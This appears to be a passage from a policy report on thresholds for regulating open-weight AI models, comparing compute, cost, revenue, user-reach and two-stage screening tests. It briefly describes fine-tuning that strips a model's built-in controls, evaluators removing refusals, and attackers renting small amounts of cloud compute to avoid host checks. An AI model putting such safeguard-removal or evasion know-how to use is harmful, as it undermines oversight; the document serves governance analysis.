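Regulators have good reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. To keep covering only the largest models, they would have to raise it about fourfold a year, from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. They would have to lower it as training became more efficient if they wanted to keep covering a fixed level of ability. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, which is the central estimate, the threshold would fall to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP over the same two years, nearly 600 times lower than under the first policy.

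In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast what would happen if the thresholds stayed the same. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 percent of it to train models for release. They divided that compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

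| Year | Total models above 10^25 by year's end | Total models above 10^26 by year's end | New models within tenfold of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The first two counts are cumulative, but the last covers only one year's releases, so subtracting each year's cumulative total from the next gives a fairer comparison. In 2028, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 and 34 would exceed 10^26, but only 15 would come within a factor of ten of the largest. Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would shorten the list for a while, but the list would soon grow again.

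The forecasts are uncertain, with 90 percent intervals for 2028 of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within the predicted range. But they built the method using data from the same years, so this supports it less than a correct forecast of later years would. Their database includes only notable models and misses some smaller ones, which makes the medians too low, but some of the models will never reach the EU market. Erben and colleagues separately forecast the number above 10^25 at three dates up to August 2026, and their range, from 25 to 2,007, is too wide to be much use to a regulator planning its staffing.

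### Following the largest model

A relative threshold is appealing because it would keep a regulator's workload roughly constant. The regulator could announce every three months that the rules apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing one. As the last column of the table shows, this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, although the 90 percent intervals run from 6 to 35.

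Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 10^26. The model is covered. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the threshold passes 10^26 six months later. Another company could then publish a model trained with the same compute and slightly better methods and have no duties, even though its model would probably be more dangerous than the one the regulator examined.

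If the rule also applied to existing models, the first company's duties would end at the same time. This might be reasonable for a closed model, which its developer can replace and withdraw. But people would still have copies of the open model, and could improve them with newer scaffolds. Lawmakers could specify that a model stays covered once it has crossed the threshold, but the second company's model would still not be covered.

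Erben and colleagues note that better defences can justify a higher threshold, but training a larger model does not in itself improve defences. A relative threshold would rise by the same amount whether or not hospitals had repaired their software.

The regulator would also need to know how much compute was used to train the largest model, which leading companies often keep secret. Erben and colleagues suggest using the trend among leading models instead, so that no single company's announcement could move the threshold. By the pre-training estimates given earlier, Kimi K3 would fall below a one-tenth threshold once the largest training run passed 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

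### Revenue and research spending

Lawmakers can make a compute threshold cover fewer developers by adding other conditions. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that federal duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. CNA reports that the company told Reuters its draft bill follows this framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes its coverage figures from the framework, so the bill's own figures are unconfirmed.

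The spending test improves on the revenue tests in California and New York. A large laboratory that is funded by investors and gives its models away may earn almost nothing, but regulators can still identify it as large if the law also counts spending. Both tests help identify companies that can afford audits.

Neither revenue nor research spending is a good guide to the danger of a published model. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, so it would be covered only if it spent more than nine times that amount on AI research. Even a profitable model may earn its developer little once the weights are public, because other companies can host it and keep the income unless the licence prevents them. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute and that a capability threshold may then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

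### Training cost

The AI Kill Switch Act would replace the threshold based on the number of operations with one based on cost, set at $100 million of training compute. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the cost from American cloud prices, so a developer could not avoid the test by getting a discount or owning its chips.

However, the threshold would rise as computing became cheaper. It is about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the H100 price used earlier. Kumar and Manning's forecast uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If the hourly price of a chip stayed the same, $100 million would buy 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 8.7 × 10^25 after two. Dangerous models would also need less compute over time, so more of them would fall below the threshold even if nobody changed the law.

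The bill's other conditions exclude most open-weight developers anyway. The company must operate the system and offer it to others through a hosted service, an interface or something similar, and posting files for download probably does not qualify. The $500 million revenue test covers the previous calendar year, so a new model could not meet it on its release date unless the government counted income from earlier versions. A company that offers a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

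A large cloud company that hosted an open model could be covered even if the original developer was not. The bill also requires the department to consider how a model's weights are made available when it updates the definitions, so the department could later write a rule that fits open releases better. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill was still in committee in late November 2026.

### Number of users

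*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes counting the people who use a model directly. Every company that serves enough users would report monthly figures for each model, including open models developed by someone else, and the regulator would add up the figures. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* reports that companies with only a few thousand users would not have to report, while a model that reached millions could face additional oversight.

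For open-weight models, this is better than counting only the original developer's customers, since a popular model may have dozens of hosts. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts because a download does not show how many people use the model or when. They also leave out people who run a model privately for themselves, because they expect this group to be too small to affect a threshold of millions.

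That omission makes sense for the risk they had in mind, a biased chatbot that gradually changes what millions of people believe. They say that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. But misuse can take only one user. The operators who attacked more than 200 organisations with ARTEX would barely have changed a monthly user count. User numbers also come too late, because by then the weights are already public.

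### Duties where the model runs

Governments could place duties on the companies that run models or rent out chips, as well as on developers. These companies still have some control after the weights are public. A host can filter requests, watch for attacks and close accounts, and a cloud provider can check who its customers are.

Ansari examined 20 such measures for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. The measures work best when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, but a host's account checks and external filters can survive it. Ansari's ratings assume large commercial providers, so they do not cover someone who runs a downloaded model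 on private hardware.

Few people own enough hardware to run the largest open models, so many attackers would have to rent it, but cloud providers would struggle to recognise them. At the speed assumed earlier for training, one attempt by Kimi K3 at AISI's simulated network would take about 14 hours on a single H100. It would perhaps take several times longer in practice, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. Checking only customers who rent thousands of chips would find large training runs but miss attacks this small. Extending the checks to everyone who rents a few chips would cover a great many ordinary businesses, and reading their requests would invade their privacy.

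Attackers could also rent computing power abroad. Erben and colleagues report that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so European rules would depend on cooperation from other governments. Duties on hosts would still make casual misuse harder, and they are the only addition considered here that can affect a model already in circulation.

### A two-stage test

A compute figure and a capability test could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Vanschoren's study for the Joint Research Centre proposes a related combination, with benchmarks for particular dangers alongside measures of general capability. For open weights, a two-stage rule could work as follows:

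1. A developer that plans to publish weights notifies the regulator if the model's total training compute will exceed 10^24 FLOP, including the compute behind any existing weights it builds on.
2. Before release, government evaluators remove the model's refusals and give it a short, automated set of security tasks.
3. If the model scores below a low screening mark, the developer can publish it. If it scores above, evaluators test it on simulated networks, with better scaffolds and after further training for attacks.
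4. The developer can publish the weights only if the model stays below the release mark in the full evaluation.

Computing for the screening test would cost at most about $400 at the price AISI recorded for GLM-5.2. This assumes five attempts at each of 70 tasks and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 875 million tokens. Staff would cost more, since someone has to load the model, remove its refusals and check that the tools work.

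The screening mark determines how many full evaluations follow. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 models a year exceed 10^24 FLOP and 20 of them are dangerous. If the test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones, evaluators must fully test 46 models and will miss 2 dangerous ones. A lower mark might flag 95 percent of the dangerous models and 25 percent of the harmless ones, which would require 89 full evaluations and miss one dangerous model. Nearly doubling the work to find one more dangerous model may be worthwhile when a model's weights can't be withdrawn after release.

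This arrangement eases the conflict between raising and lowering the threshold. Regulators could lower the compute figure as training became more efficient without imposing the full duties on every model above it. By the estimates given earlier, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 all exceed 10^24 FLOP of training compute, so each would need the screening test. GLM-5.3 would need its own test even though it shares a base model with GLM-5.2.

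The screening score would also help regulators check what developers report. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such a model might come from an efficient developer, but it might also have had an undeclared training run or been distilled from a much stronger model.

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would soon be too high. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, an ability that requires 10^25 FLOP today would require less than 10^24 in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would cover many more models. By the end of 2023, Kumar and Manning's database contained 19 models above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and it probably omitted many of the smaller ones.

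Small modifications would be even harder to handle. Because the rule counts the compute behind existing weights, anyone who published a slightly altered copy of Kimi K3 would have to wait for a test. Exempting small changes would recreate the gap in the EU's one-third rule. Websites that host models could run the screening test automatically, but testing the more than 8,000 altered models that CBS News found would cost over $3 million at $400 each, though many are probably smaller and cheaper to run. Testing on these websites would still miss models that people modified privately.

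A security test would also pass a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon. Regulators could add a biology test, but they can screen only for dangers they have thought of. A developer outside their reach could also skip both stages and upload the weights to a foreign website, where people in any country could download them.
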